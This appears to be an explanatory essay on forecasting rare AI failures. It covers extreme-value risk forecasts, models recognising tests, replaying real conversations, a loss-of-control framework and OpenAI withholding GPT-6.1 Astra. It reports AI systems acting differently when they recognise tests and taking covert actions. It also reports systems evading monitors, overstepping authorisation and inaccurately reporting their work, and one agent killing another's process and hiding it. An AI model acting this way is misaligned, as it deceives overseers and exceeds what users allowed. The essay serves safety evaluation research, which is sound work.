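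The ratio of use to testing is also much larger for language models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A behaviour that occurs once per million queries has a 99% chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests, yet a billion queries will contain about 1,000 cases of it. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 clean tests rule out only rates above 3 in 10,000, so a billion queries could still contain up to 300,000 cases.

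A language model may also detect a test and respond differently than it would in real use, and running more tests of the same kind does not solve that problem.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

Language models usually draw each token at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 99 times and dangerous instructions the hundredth time. A tester who takes one answer per query records only a refusal. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, instead measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolate from the queries with the highest probabilities:

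1. Collect test queries, say 1,000, from the same distribution as the queries expected in use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p, by sampling many answers or by reading the model's own token probabilities.
3. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to ln n, where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least as high.
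5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, which gives a straight line.

For example, suppose that the worst of 100 queries typically has an elicitation probability of 0.03%, and the worst of 1,000 has one of 1.8%. Then −ln p falls from 8 to 4. If the scores follow a straight line, −ln p halves again with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2 at 10,000 and 1 at 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 14% and 37%. A tester who took a single answer to each of the 1,000 queries would probably not have seen the behaviour, but in a deployment of 100,000 queries the worst query would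 produce it more than a third of the time.

Harm can be likely across many queries even when no single query is likely to cause it. If 500,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is over 99%.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of settings, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were that close. The average error there was larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. Most of these large misses involved tiny probabilities. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to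 all the scores.

A forecast that is accurate only to within a factor of ten is crude, since a forecast of 1,000 cases could mean anything from 100 to 10,000. It is still much more informative than a test that found no cases, and it may be enough to decide whether a model needs another safeguard before release.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because that takes little compute. In a smaller experiment closer to real misuse, the group sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The group also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions, again with fairly small errors, but these answers may not reflect what an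 agent does with tools.

The method assumes that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study cases where this assumption fails, though they point out that adversaries adapt their queries to the model and that users may use it in new ways. They also checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses spans six. They expect the line to continue, but checking that would require billions of queries.

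### Later work on rare behaviour

A rare failure can come from an unusual query, an unlikely response to an ordinary query, or an unlikely response to an unusual one. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists recent work on each. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of individual rare events by sampling adaptively among the network's internal activations. Its estimates could replace the compute-intensive repeated sampling in step 2 of the forecasting method.

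Developers also want to know what a rare failure would look like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests algorithms meant to produce probable transcripts of a given behaviour without searching through millions of ordinary ones. None of the earlier training methods it examined beat the simple baseline of sampling from the model until enough examples appear and then training the model on them. That baseline becomes impractical when the behaviour is rare enough.

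### When the system recognises a test

Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in 1% of the situations it classifies as real use and never in those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 99% of tests, then 10,000 tests will produce about one violation, a rate of 0.01%. If it mistakes 5% of real use for testing, its violation rate in real use will be 0.95%, or 95 times the measured rate. A million tests would only narrow the statistical interval around 0.01%. The theorem on predicting an agent from its behaviour implies the same, since an observer learns little about how an agent behaves under a condition that rarely occurs in the record.

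In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert action, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, they found that it reduced covert actions. They therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from recognising tests.

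*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured recognition in a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, in three ways. For the first row below, a separate copy of the model classified each record as a test or real use. For the other rows, a monitor read the model's reasoning.

| Measure | Alignment tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the record as a test | at least 98.9% | 5.38% |
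| Reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning considers how the answer will be graded or overseen | 62–76% | 0.12% |

The first row measures the model's ability to recognise a test but doesn't show that the model used it. The separate copy was asked directly and relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The third row is more worrying because nobody asked the model to think about oversight. None of the rows gives the size of the error in a safety test's results, which depends on how much the model's behaviour changes when it recognises the test.

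### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI try to avoid such cues by using real conversations as tests. They take users' conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and let the new model write the next answer. Automated graders then count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. On all three measures of recognition, the rates in these replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

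The group compared its predictions with the rates after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate had changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. Where the replays could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, the replays were right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%.

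But for GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did better only where behaviour had changed substantially. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the rate in real use was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the real service, which they can fix. They froze the GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the outcomes, but they had changed their method after the model was already in use, so this was not quite a forecast made before release.

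Agent tasks are harder to replay than conversations, because one task can involve hundreds of commands to other programs. Letting an unreleased model send those commands to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The group therefore had a second language model imitate the other programs' responses, with access to copies of the code, past responses and read-only network services. A language-model judge then picked the imitation as the real record 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

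Replays can still miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Old conversations also contain no examples of users working with abilities that earlier models lacked.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees began using a model trained for long tasks, it failed in ways that the company's pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited use.

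### Predicting loss of control

Developers cannot wait for some failures to occur and then count them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, try to predict whether an AI system could escape effective human control from tests of simpler behaviours. They borrow from criminology the idea that harmful conduct requires a motive, an ability and weak control. They measure three corresponding factors, each between 0 and 1:

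- *misaligned motive* (M), including power-seeking and self-preservation
- *harm-enabling capability* (C), including hacking and working without supervision
- *monitoring evasion* (E), including deception and sabotage of the monitor

The tests consist of 29 tasks covering 13 such aspects. The overall score is the product M × C × E, so a low value for any factor keeps the score low. For example, factors of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4 give a score of 0.11, and lowering the last factor to 0.1 reduces the score to 0.03. The 13 models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

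The researchers built 20 simulated scenarios, each with 20 variants, to check the score. A model failed a case if it completed a harmful task and another model, GPT-4.1, did not detect this from the record. In one scenario, an agent that was short of memory on a shared computer shut down another agent's program and passed this off as routine. Across the 13 models, the score had a correlation of 0.84 with the average failure rate, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. Across individual combinations of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for only about a third of the variation. The score is therefore better at ranking models than at predicting which situation will make a particular model fail.

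Even the figure of 0.84 is imprecise. Its 95% interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.95 if the 13 models were independent, but five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. The scenarios also combine the same aspects that the score measures, and some include instructions to misbehave. In one, the agent was told to hide a copy of a malicious program before deleting the original. A failure there shows that the model is willing to follow a bad instruction more than it shows that the model has a motive of its own.

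Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the score only in simulations and that multiplying the factors leaves out their finer interactions. The models may also recognise that they are being tested, since they scored an average of 0.71 on awareness of their situation. If they recognise both the simple tests and the scenarios, the two sets of results can agree with each other without matching how the models behave in use.

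The framework may be more useful for diagnosis. Qwen3.5-27B failed 32% of the cases. Further training on its weakest aspects of motive reduced this to 25% with little loss of general ability, and telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect reduced it to 22%. These reductions were also measured only in the simulated scenarios.

### A limit that GPT-6.1 Astra did not meet

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission and used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also less accurate than its predecessor in reporting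 what it had and hadn't done.

"Stay within the authorised scope" is a much less precise bound on behaviour than a geofence. A user who asks an agent to tidy a folder probably permits it to delete duplicates, but not the only copy of a contract. Engineers can enforce a crude version of the bound, for instance by denying the agent access to the network or other folders. Within the permitted folders, the limit depends on what the user meant, and the developer can only influence how well the model stays within it.

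Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. An agent that asks permission at every step rarely oversteps, but it saves its user little work. A bus detector involves a similar trade-off, because making it miss fewer buses also makes it stop the car for more yellow lorries.

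A few clear violations are enough to show that a model does not reliably stay in scope. This holds even if the model can recognise tests, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will probably overstep at least as often once deployed as it did in testing.

In the summer before the decision, OpenAI agents being tested gained unauthorised access to outside systems. OpenAI had also paused work on its most capable models after a training incident on 20 September, but Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that this incident involved a different model.

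### Safety cases before training

The day after the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. According to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI calls writing a safety case before a large training run an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make such cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

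Under the guidelines, developers would check training tasks for ways to cheat, isolate the model from outside systems, and monitor it live, with an alarm that can pause the run automatically. They would track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set limits beyond which work could not proceed. Automated graders would not see the model's written reasoning, since rewarding acceptable-looking reasoning could teach the model to hide what monitors look for. Senior managers would approve each run, and staff would record any dissent beforehand.

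A safety case for a training run is unusually difficult to make because the model does not exist yet. Evidence about its behaviour must come from earlier models, and GPT-6.1 Astra had just shown that a successor can be worse. The case must therefore rely heavily on containment, which engineers can inspect and attack before the run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, takes this approach. The company says it has introduced safety cases and now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

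Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomes the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, but doubts that even full compliance would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, and he wants developers to count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Counting attempts would also improve the statistics, because they are more common than successes. Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that OpenAI assumes training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks the company should train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems.

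On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry agree on capability thresholds and that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing one. At the first threshold, developers would have to be able to reliably monitor the model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

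Perplexity contains no information about whether an agent stays in scope. The proposal uses it only to determine when a developer must produce evidence of safety, and it has weaknesses even in that role. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.
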